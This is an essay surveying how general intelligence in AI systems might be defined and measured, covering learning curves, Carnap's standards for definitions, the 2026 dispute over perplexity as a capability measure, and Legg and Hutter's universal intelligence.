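# How general intelligence should be defined and measured in artificial systems

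## What a definition of general intelligence has to do

General intelligence is, loosely, the ability to deal well with many kinds of problems, including new ones. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century. Computer scientists adapted the term for machines as artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they have never agreed on what it means.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term "artificial general intelligence" to the late 1990s and early 2000s. The chess computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov, and some researchers felt that colleagues who trained computers on single games had lost sight of the original goal, a broadly capable, humanlike machine. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, remembers the term as an insult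 to everyone with narrower aims. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. As robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, common definitions narrowed, on Mitchell's account, to cognitive tasks and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

### One word for skill, breadth and learning speed

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tests look. Charles Spearman discovered this pattern in 1904, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that later researchers have consistently replicated it. The pattern is the basis for the much-debated "general factor". High scorers also tend to learn faster. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes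 a study in which people with little or no musical experience took cognitive ability tests and were then taught a simple piano piece. General intelligence accounted for about 30% of the differences in how quickly they learned.

Thirty percent leaves a lot unexplained, and some evidence points the other way. In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found strong support in a large sample for an earlier claim that students who use educational software learn at strikingly similar rates. The two results may be compatible, since software that breaks a subject into small steps could reduce differences that show up in a piano lesson. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the whole idea of general intelligence because, she argues, abilities can work against each other. In her example, young children learn fast and flexibly, but their fast-changing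 minds make them poor long-term planners. Still, skill, breadth and quick learning go together often enough in people that using one word for all three causes little trouble in daily life.

A machine that does well at one task may not do well at others. Deep Blue played better chess than any human and could do nothing else. Chen (2026) points out in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that researchers have built a program specifically to solve IQ-test problems. Its score doesn't indicate how well it would do at anything outside the test.

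Skill and learning come apart just as easily. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the reason in a few symbols. Let S(t) be a system's problem-solving ability at time t. Let S′(t) be the rate at which that ability grows, which is the limit of

(S(t) − S(t₀)) / (t − t₀)

as the interval between t₀ and t shrinks to nothing. People start life with roughly similar abilities, so S(t₀) varies little, and whoever scores higher years later has usually learned faster. Computer programs have no such common starting point. Suppose two programs both score 90 on a test after ten days, and that one of them scored 90 at the start while the other scored 10. One has gained nothing and the other has gained eight points a day on average, but nobody could tell this from the final scores. An ordinary program never improves: S(t) is a constant and S′(t) is zero. A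 machine-learning system, in the usual arrangement, improves during training and then levels off.

Wang concludes that the rate should be called "intelligence" and the level "skill" or "expertise". The argument establishes that the two need separate measurements. It doesn't settle which one to call intelligence, and Wang's historical support for that choice is weaker. The original intelligence quotient divided a person's mental age by their age in years, which gives an average rate of growth since birth. Modern tests instead rank people against one another, so a score reflects learning speed only to the extent that everyone compared had similar time and opportunity to learn.

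### What the existing definitions pick out

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Many of the shorter ones fit one of three accounts:

- On the learning-speed account, intelligence is how fast and how accurately a system comes to grasp something new. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow described it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". For the AI researcher Roger Schank it "means getting better over time".
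- On the skill account, intelligence is how well a system performs tasks, however it came to do so. Minsky's version was "the ability to solve hard problems".
- On the breadth account, intelligence is a matter of how many kinds of ability a system has and how even they are. Hassan Masum and colleagues came close with "doing well at a broad range of tasks", though their wording leaves out evenness.

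Many of the listed definitions fit more than one account. A statement signed by 52 experts mentions reasoning, planning and quick learning together. Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", combines skill with breadth. They think many of the definitions mean the same thing in different words, and they see no need to mention learning separately, because the ability to learn and adapt enables an agent to succeed in many environments. But if the range is narrow enough for designers to prepare a system in advance for every environment in it, the system can succeed without learning anything.

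Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, takes nearly the opposite view of three prominent recent proposals, which define general intelligence by performance, by a profile of mental abilities and by efficiency in learning. He writes that these "are three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. This seems right for machines. The two imaginary programs above are equally skilled but learn at very different speeds, and rewording the definitions won't make them equal on both.

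### Some terms

An agent is the system being evaluated, and its environment is whatever it acts on and receives observations from. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, and the flat it cleans is its environment. A reward is a number that the environment returns to the agent to show how well it is doing, like the points scored after a move in an arcade game. A world model is an agent's internal account of how its environment works, which it uses to predict what will happen next. People rely on a world model when they reach for the light switch in their own bedroom in the dark.

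Psychologists also distinguish fluid from crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is reasoning about new problems, such as working out how to use a foreign ticket machine when you can't read the instructions. Crystallized intelligence is the use of acquired knowledge, such as knowing what a return ticket is. Abstract pattern puzzles test fluid intelligence, and vocabulary questions test crystallized intelligence. Deary and colleagues report that average scores on fluid tests decline from young or middle adulthood, while crystallized scores stay fairly stable into older age.

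Fluid intelligence is similar to learning speed but not the same. A single unfamiliar puzzle shows how well someone reasons on the spot, but to measure how fast they learn, a tester has to track their score over repeated attempts, which psychologists call dynamic testing.

### Definition, measure and threshold

Arguments about AGI often confuse three tasks: defining a property, measuring how much of it a system has, and setting the threshold at which a label applies. People keep these tasks separate with fever. Physicists define temperature through the motion of molecules, thermometers measure it, and doctors choose the temperature above which they diagnose a fever. Two doctors who disagree about that threshold can still trust the same thermometer.

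Wang insists that the definition has to come before measurement, because different definitions require different measurements. The field's best-known slogan, the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 line that "intelligence is what the tests test", seems to skip the definition. Chen treats the line as a definition that Boring defended, while Deary and colleagues read it as a description of what someone unfamiliar with the research findings would think. In his next sentence, which both sources quote, Boring calls the definition narrow and offers it as a starting point for discussing the tests, which suggests he meant it as provisional rather than as a finished theory.

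Something similar happens with AI benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks developers use to compare systems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that evaluators often treat high scores on many tasks as generality, without anyone having argued that AGI should mean this. The paper would require anyone who claims AGI to name the range of tasks the claim covers, arguing that the claim otherwise has no definite meaning.

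Even a good definition of intelligence may not provide a way to measure it numerically. Wang points out that people can sometimes compare two things without being able to measure either, because the property has no natural unit or because some pairs can't be ranked. If one system does better on half the tests and another does better on the rest, neither is necessarily more intelligent. He suggests using a relative rank, where a system that beats 80% of those it has been compared with gets an "IQ" of 80. This rank can change whenever new systems join the comparison, so a threshold on that scale would not mark a fixed level of intelligence.

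Thresholds for general intelligence are partly a matter of choice. Aguilera Briones separates definitions that describe something measurable from thresholds that companies or contracts set by fiat, for instance to decide when a commercial right begins or ends. He also shows that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. Someone has to settle these points before any test result can count for or against the claim, yet public announcements usually leave them open. For example, Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" in September 2026 but left users to decide whether the new model met the definition. Government policies that mention AGI leave the same points open, and Mitchell warns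 that a change of definition could change how those policies apply.

### Standards for judging a definition

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap explained how to compare definitions of a vague word. He used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that can be used in its place. He held that no replacement is the correct one, because the old concept is too vague to determine one. We can only judge whether a proposal is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. Legg and Hutter similarly doubt that any definition of intelligence is objectively the right one, but find some clearly more precise and more general than others.

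Carnap named four standards, each of which a definition can meet more or less fully. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) adapts them to AI, and Chen applies them to six families of definition.

The first requirement on Carnap's list is similarity to ordinary use, which means the new concept should work in most cases where people used the old one. Chen's example of a definition that fails this requirement is intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with intelligence. Some departures from ordinary use are acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives Carnap's own example, in which biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept served their research better. A more recent example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, is the 2006 definition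 of "planet", which kept eight planets and excluded Pluto.

Exactness means that the rules for using the concept leave little room for interpretation. Chen is suspicious of definitions that rely on words like "broad", "deep" and "complex", because readers can stretch them. Minsky's "hard problems" is inexact for the same reason, and so is "a wide range of environments" unless someone specifies the range.

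A fruitful concept helps researchers state general laws and make predictions. An exact definition isn't enough to make a concept fruitful. Carnap noted that some psychologists had defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, found no laws connecting it to anything else, and eventually discarded it. The same could happen with AI benchmarks. Chen therefore considers whether researchers can afford to run a test and whether a system that does better on it also tends to do better in similar situations outside it.

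Simplicity matters least. Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that do about equally well on the other standards.

Peter Strawson objected that explication does not solve the original problem and only manages "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language, so a clearer question is an improvement even when the old one disappears. How strongly the objection applies to intelligence depends on who is asking. An exact measure of how quickly a machine picks up unfamiliar puzzles does not tell a hospital whether the machine can do a radiologist's work.

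"General intelligence" may name more than one property, with no broader concept that covers them all. Carnap found this with "probability", which people used for both the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, so he kept two concepts. If "general intelligence" is similar, a search for the single best definition will fail, and researchers would do better to say which property they mean each time.

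Comparing machines with people calls for a fifth standard in addition to Carnap's four: researchers should be able to measure the property in both. Otherwise, phrases like "human-level" make no sense. Chen shows how a definition can fail this standard without anyone noticing. If intelligence were the ability to make the best use of one's memory, the word would mean different things for computers and people, because engineers can add memory to a computer but not to a person. A separate IQ test for machines would have a similar defect, because a score of 130 would mean one thing for a machine and another for a person.

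Wang is sceptical of many such comparisons. He thinks it "totally pointless" to use human problems to test the intelligence of a robot whose sensors and limbs are quite unlike ours. But he is objecting to giving people and machines the same test questions, and intelligence could still be a property they share. He accepts that people and adaptive machines can be compared, provided testers look at how scores change with experience.

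## Intelligence as fast and accurate grasp of an environment

The learning-speed account equates intelligence with a fast and accurate grasp of the unfamiliar. The argument for it starts from the fact that knowledge goes out of date. A clerk who has mastered a hospital's booking software loses most of that advantage when the hospital replaces it. Lists of tasks also go out of date, because nobody can write down today all the work that people will want done in twenty years. A system that quickly understands whatever it meets can learn the new software and the new work as they appear, while a system that can't learn is limited to the skills it already has, however many those are.

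In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a mind's generality should be judged by its learning rather than its stock of knowledge. They reason that our distant ancestors never built a skyscraper or a moon rocket, so evolution couldn't have put the knowledge for either into our genes, and people must have learned it.

They also describe two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, so she would score higher on a test of those routes. Beth does better on every other journey and can work out how to avoid rush-hour traffic, because she has a world model of the town, while Alice has a few separate skills.

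Wang makes a similar argument about aliens in the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Most people agree that a creature from another planet could be intelligent, but because it evolved somewhere quite different, it might fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they can't do. Wang thinks it would be ridiculous to judge such a creature by the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He would check whether it can adapt to a novel environment. This is a good argument against defining intelligence by a list of human tasks, but it is weaker against a skill account with a wider range of tasks, such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which covers every environment a computer could simulate.

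### Adaptation, prediction and steering

Researchers who hold some version of this view disagree about what a system has to grasp and whether it also has to use what it has grasped.

Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources", in a 2019 definition that Chen quotes. The scarcity is essential because a system that already knows everything relevant, or has time to check every possibility, has no need to adapt. Wang suspects that people would never have developed most of their mental faculties without this scarcity. Chen points out that adapting includes changing the environment to suit oneself, and that it means making full use of what one has, so an intelligent system can still fail. Chen also reports a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, in which 56% agreed with Wang's definition,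 more than with any of the eight others presented.

Chen objects that adaptation is too broad. Tardigrades survive freezing and extreme pressure, some viruses infect several host species, and birds migrate with the help of instinct, yet few people would call any of this intelligent. Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* excludes most of these cases by separating instinct, which a species inherits, from intelligence, which produces behaviour that an individual learns from its own experience. By this definition, a tardigrade's toughness is not intelligence. Bacteria that adjust to their surroundings within a lifetime would still count as slightly intelligent, which is acceptable if intelligence comes in degrees.

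The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation, and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". Science fits the learning-speed account because nobody can look up the answer to an open research question, and a scientist has to decide which experiments are worth the resources they use.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as predicting what will happen and steering events to the outcomes one wants. A mind is more general if it can do both in a wider range of environments. They admit they can't define this formally because they have no way to quantify environments or challenges. They still rank the algorithm behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as more general than Deep Blue. Deep Blue played only chess, while variants of AlphaGo's algorithm also played excellent chess and did well at Atari video games. But engineers trained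 a separate player for each game, and the finished Go player couldn't play chess. Anyone who measures learning speed therefore has to say whether the agent is the learning algorithm or the trained player it produces.

Chen combines prediction with benefit. The starting point is a theory from brain science called predictive processing, on which the brain constantly predicts what will happen and corrects itself when it turns out to be wrong. Someone who has allowed thirty minutes to walk to class, and who notices after twenty that they are only halfway, revises the prediction and starts to run. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction, and divides it into three parts:

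- Spontaneous prediction is slow and deliberate, such as planning a route through a city. The person simulates what would happen and revises the odds as news comes in.
- Reactive prediction is quick pattern recognition set off by an event, such as a truck coming towards you.
- "Gainability" is the capacity to profit from predictions. It consists of thinking up possible actions and judging how good their outcomes would be.

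Chen accepts the learning-speed account only in part, treating learning efficiency, or how quickly a system's predictions become accurate, as one aspect of intelligence. Chen rejects it as the whole definition, partly because studies find that children learn better than adults, which would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. That implication has some support, since scores on tests of fluid intelligence do fall with age. Still, most people would trust an adult over a child to handle a new tax form, and a definition that ignored the adult's accumulated knowledge would leave out part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

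### The argument that human intelligence isn't general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, take an unusual route to the learning-speed account. They deny that human intelligence is general at all. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival. Walking feels easy to people and chess feels hard, but chess is the easier of the two for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest chess player in history, yet programs that are fairly easy to write now play far better. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

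Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that, and say it would hardly matter if it were true, because the time, memory and attention people actually have let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

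Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same facts about chess and still call humans general, because people can learn far more kinds of things than mice or Deep Blue can. In this comparative sense, no one has to be able to learn everything to be general. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "general" means reaching a maximum or ranking high on a scale. Goldfeder and colleagues show that humans are nowhere near the maximum, but they don't show that a scale would be useless.

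They sort existing definitions by whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or only to learn them, and by whether the tasks include everything, everything important, or only what humans do. They then apply three tests: a definition must describe something achievable, be consistent, and allow people to measure progress. They argue that Legg and Hutter's definition fails the first test because no system with finite resources could perform well in all computable environments. The AI researcher François Chollet's definition, based on efficiency in acquiring skills, is closest to their own, but they think he contradicts himself by calling human intelligence general "in a limited sense". OpenAI's phrase about outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" fails the third test because the list of tasks to check keeps growing.

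They base the claim that complete generality is impossible on the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Averaged over every possible problem, no learning algorithm does better than any other, so an algorithm that gains on some problems must lose on the rest. The theorem is correct, but its average includes problems with no pattern. The real world is full of patterns, and an algorithm that exploits the common ones can do well on many real problems while losing only on problems nobody will face. Legg and Hutter's measure also gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem's uniform average doesn't apply to it directly. The practical objection about finite resources remains.

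Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It wouldn't have to master all these tasks at once. They measure this intelligence by how fast the system acquires new skills, and they reject checklists of fixed competencies because the number of possible skills has no limit.

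They also make a prediction about engineering, which is that specialists will win. They point to AlphaFold, a system that greatly improved predictions of protein structure because its designers concentrated on that one problem. Training a system on several tasks can make it worse at each of them when the tasks compete for the same capacity. They would not have the same AI fold both proteins and laundry. For the broad knowledge that quick adaptation requires, they recommend world models and training on unlabelled data, and they are sceptical of language models that produce text one piece at a time. LeCun's argument for that scepticism is that if each piece has a chance e of being wrong, a sequence of n pieces is entirely right with probability

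(1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1% chance of error, a hundred pieces in a row come out right only about 37% of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never goes back to fix one. The second assumption doesn't hold for language models that check and revise their work. General-purpose training has also taken these models further than the argument suggests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of them had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, where a single uncorrected error can ruin a long proof. These objections don't affect the proposed measure, which doesn't depend on how a system is built. Someone could accept speed of adaptation as the definition of intelligence and still expect a single large model to score highest.

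### A learning curve

We can make "fast and accurate" exact by placing an agent in an unfamiliar environment and recording how often its predictions are right after each step of experience, such as one move in a game or one observation. This produces a learning curve, a(t), which gives the agent's accuracy at step t. A perfect learner's curve would reach 100% almost at once.

Real learning curves can cross. Chen describes one student who learns quickly up to about 90% and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but learns faster after that point, and asks which is more intelligent. In a simplified case, two agents have to predict which of two doors will open. Agent A guesses for 5 steps, with 50% accuracy, and is right 80% of the time from then on. Agent B guesses for 40 steps and is right 99% of the time from then on. Perhaps A has learned a rough rule of thumb while B has worked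 out the mechanism.

An obvious way to combine speed and accuracy is to average accuracy over the first T steps. For any T of 40 or more, the averages are

A: (5 × 0.50 + (T − 5) × 0.80) / T = 0.80 − 1.5/T

B: (40 × 0.50 + (T − 40) × 0.99) / T = 0.99 − 19.6/T

The two averages are equal when 0.19 × T = 18.1, at about 95 steps. A's average is higher before that point and B's is higher afterwards.

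| Steps so far | A's average accuracy | B's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 77.0% | 59.8% |
| 95 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 200 | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| 1,000 | 79.9% | 97.0% |

Which agent is more intelligent therefore depends on the choice of T. A tourist visiting a city for a weekend should learn its buses the way A does, while someone about to spend a year driving one of them should learn the way B does.

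Other ways of getting a single number involve a similar choice. A tester could set no end point and instead count each step slightly less than the one before, on the grounds that early success matters more. A scores higher if each step counts 2% less, and B scores higher if each counts 1% less. They tie at about 1.4%, so the choice of percentage in effect sets how much speed matters relative to accuracy. A tester could also measure how long each agent takes to reach a pass mark. A reaches a pass mark of 75% in 35 fewer steps than B, but it never reaches one of 90%.

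Wang's rate of growth has the same problem. Both agents improve in a single jump, so their instantaneous rates of growth are zero almost all the time, and their average rates over an interval depend on when the interval ends.

Chen thinks crossing curves count heavily against defining intelligence as learning efficiency. They do rule out a single ranking of all systems for every purpose, but researchers can still compare two systems at a stated horizon or publish the whole curve. Sometimes one curve is above another throughout, and then the comparison has the same result at every horizon.

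### Steps, seconds, computation or energy

The example measured speed in steps of experience. If A takes ten seconds per step and B takes one, A needs 50 seconds to reach 80%, while B needs only 40 seconds to reach 99%. A is never ahead when speed is measured in seconds. If B also runs on a warehouse full of chips and A runs on a phone, A could be ahead again when measured by energy used.

Learning speed can be measured in experience, time, or computation and energy, and the right measure depends on the purpose. Experience is the scarce resource for a doctor who will see only five patients with a rare disease, and for a robot that may break something each time it tries. Seconds matter most to a driver. Computation and energy determine how much the learning costs. Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge both the speed and the efficiency of learning "under realistic resource constraints", but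 they don't choose a single measure.

Counting steps is a practical way to compare people and machines, because a tester can allow both the same number of moves. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 does roughly this with unfamiliar games. Steps are easy to define in a turn-based game but hard to define elsewhere. A language model can take in an entire manual as one input, while a person reading it over a weekend has thousands of separate experiences, and it isn't obvious how many steps either has taken.

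The choice of clock also determines whether faster hardware makes a system more intelligent. If A moves to a machine that runs twice as fast, its curve stays the same in steps but takes half as long in seconds. Chen reports that some researchers want to hold hardware and prior knowledge equal, so that any remaining difference must come from the algorithm. This is possible for two programs on the same computer, but not for a person and a program, because nobody can run a human brain on the program's hardware.

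If intelligence is making full use of limited resources, as Wang defines it, a faster chip improves the results without improving the intelligence. But the effects of hardware and intelligence are hard to separate. When the environment sets a deadline for each move, a faster machine can consider more explanations before it acts, and it may then need fewer steps. Chen counts reaction speed as part of intelligence because quick reactions help an agent benefit from its predictions. The safest course is to fix the time and computation allowed per step and report both next to the curve.

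### Head starts

Agent C has been through this environment before, so it predicts the doors with 99% accuracy from the first step. Its average accuracy is higher than A's or B's at every horizon, even though it has learned nothing new.

Subtracting each agent's starting accuracy corrects for C, whose gain is then zero, but not for agent D, which has practised on a thousand similar pairs of doors. D starts at 50% like the other agents, sees one door open, recognises the pattern and is right from then on. Its curve looks like very fast learning, though most of the learning took place earlier, where the tester couldn't see it. This is a serious difficulty with language models, because their developers train them on so much text that few environments are entirely new to them.

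Testers can't usefully demand agents with no prior knowledge, because the No Free Lunch theorem implies that a learner with no assumptions about the world has no advantage over guessing. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this and say that quick adaptation requires a model with strong assumptions. Chen likewise treats prior knowledge as the material from which an agent builds its predictions. For example, someone who knows nothing about a city can still find its museum because they know that locals give directions.

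A tester can use environments that no contestant has met in any form, or estimate how much each contestant already knew and correct for it, as Chollet proposes. In Wang's terms, D has expertise in door puzzles, including expertise in learning them, which differs from a general ability to learn. Testing D in several unrelated environments would distinguish the two, since practice with doors shouldn't help it learn a card game.

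### Understanding without acting

Chen's definition of intelligence requires an agent to benefit from its predictions. If intelligence were just accurate prediction, two people who both expect rain would be equally intelligent even if only one of them took an umbrella, which Chen finds hard to accept. Chen adds that weather-forecasting systems would also count as intelligent, which most people would deny.

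Requiring an agent to benefit from its predictions makes its intelligence depend on its goals. The person without the umbrella, for example, may enjoy getting wet. Some researchers who favour prediction leave benefit out because whether an action is beneficial depends partly on the observer's opinion. An animal that licks its wound looks clever to someone who thinks licking helps healing and foolish to someone who thinks it causes infection. Chen rightly replies that the ordinary idea of intelligence already depends on beliefs and desires. But Chen also criticises definitions based on reward because a person may play a puzzle game for fun while a machine plays it for points, so their scores are not comparable. Benefit has the same problem, since a tester comparing how much the two gain from their predictions would need to know what each was trying to gain.

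Chen gives a good reason to keep the measurements separate. A chess player should predict a televised game exactly as well as their own, because taking part doesn't affect the accuracy of the prediction. Thinking up a good move is a separate ability, and someone could have either one without much of the other. A tester could therefore record an agent's predictions on one curve and its success at reaching an assigned goal on another. The weather system would do well on the first and have no second curve, which describes it better than calling it "intelligent" or "not intelligent".

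Some kinds of understanding require action, at least while the agent is learning. Someone who watches a barometer for a year can predict storms from it, but to test whether the barometer causes the weather, they have to push the needle and see whether a storm follows. In an environment like this, an agent that can't experiment will learn the causes more slowly or not at all.

### Who chooses the environments

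A system that learns card games in minutes may take weeks to learn to walk. Chen gives the example of a history teacher who is impressive in that subject but struggles with physics. Chen also discusses a proposal to add up an agent's results over all environments. This is impossible in practice because nobody can list every environment, and any sample will favour some agents over others.

Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks beyond human reach to those with "utility", to exclude an endless supply of useless ones. They acknowledge that they haven't defined utility, which might mean economic value or whatever a society agrees is important, and they consider the choice largely irrelevant to their argument. The choice matters more for measurement, because if utility means economic value, their range of tasks moves towards OpenAI's, which they reject as impossible to assess. They say that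 a definition based on learning comes with a clear metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, while a definition based on performance leads to an endless list of benchmarks. But speed of adaptation has to be measured on particular tasks, so checking whether a system can adapt to exceed humans at any human task would take just as long a list, and would also require recording a learning curve for each task.

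The learning-speed account still has one advantage. A skill test loses its value once developers have trained for its tasks, but a tester who measures learning can keep inventing environments. If an agent quickly understands thirty environments that were unknown to its developers, that is fair evidence that it will quickly understand another of a similar kind. A tester can't check the claim that an agent "learns fast" unless it names the kind of environment, as in "it learns new puzzle games in fewer moves than most people."

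### The dispute over perplexity

If accurate prediction is central to intelligence, the simplest test would be to measure prediction directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed something close to this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He writes that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. He recommends using a measure called perplexity to compare developers' models and as a basis for shared safety standards.

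Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability p that it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for each of the N tokens in a text that the model did not see in training, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

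loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

This average is the log-perplexity, or loss, and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower values of both are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the groundbreaking mathematics began at about 0.76. By Raschka's formula, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 47% as the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, fitted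 two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures but points out that they changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously during those years, mostly through training after the prediction stage. He also notes that models split text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens has more to predict each time, so its loss can be higher even if the model is no worse. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions that OpenAI's text sample was small.

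Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it to limit development. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them, loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they practise tasks for reward. Developers can also change the loss figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. Finally, a limit on loss would encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

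Kaplan supports the first of these by setting loss beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
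| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three Anthropic models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

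These figures are strong evidence that perplexity does not fully measure what a model can do. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which, according to Kaplan, would base limits on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would combine a capability score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of predictive accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that it doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, because it rewards confidence as well. Suppose one model gives the correct answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 60%. Its top answer is always right, and its loss (the logarithm of perplexity) is 0.51. A second model gives the correct answer a probability of 95% on nine questions out of ten and 5% on the tenth. It is wrong a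 tenth of the time, but its loss is only 0.35. This is a defect for someone who only needs the right answer, but someone placing bets has reason to prefer the second model.

If intelligence is learning speed, perplexity has a more basic problem, because developers measure it after training has ended. It shows how well a model predicts but not how quickly it learned to. The steep fall in 2026 shows how fast OpenAI improved from one model to the next, but the models could all have learned at the same speed. Because a model uses the earlier part of a document to predict the later part, a tester could measure learning by giving it a long program in a newly invented programming language and plotting its loss from the first line to the last. The loss would drop early and steeply if the model picked up the rules quickly, but not if it relied on what it already knew.

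## Intelligence as success across all computable environments

Anyone who measures learning has to decide which environments to use and how long to run them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid both decisions by including every environment that a computer could simulate. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines their measure, universal intelligence, as a formula for an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

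### Building the measure

At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and before they settle, the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar and a wrong one earns nothing. The guesses are the player's actions, the settled coins are the observation, and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) write that practically any problem fits this format, from playing chess to writing an award-winning novel.

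The next step is to score one agent in one environment. Simply adding up rewards doesn't work, because over an endless run a good agent and a mediocre one could both reach infinity. Legg and Hutter considered counting each reward slightly less than the one before. But if each step counts 5% less, the agent in effect looks only about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need a longer view. They didn't want to choose a percentage, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's value V in an environment is then its expected total, meaning the average over all the ways chance could turn out:

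V = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

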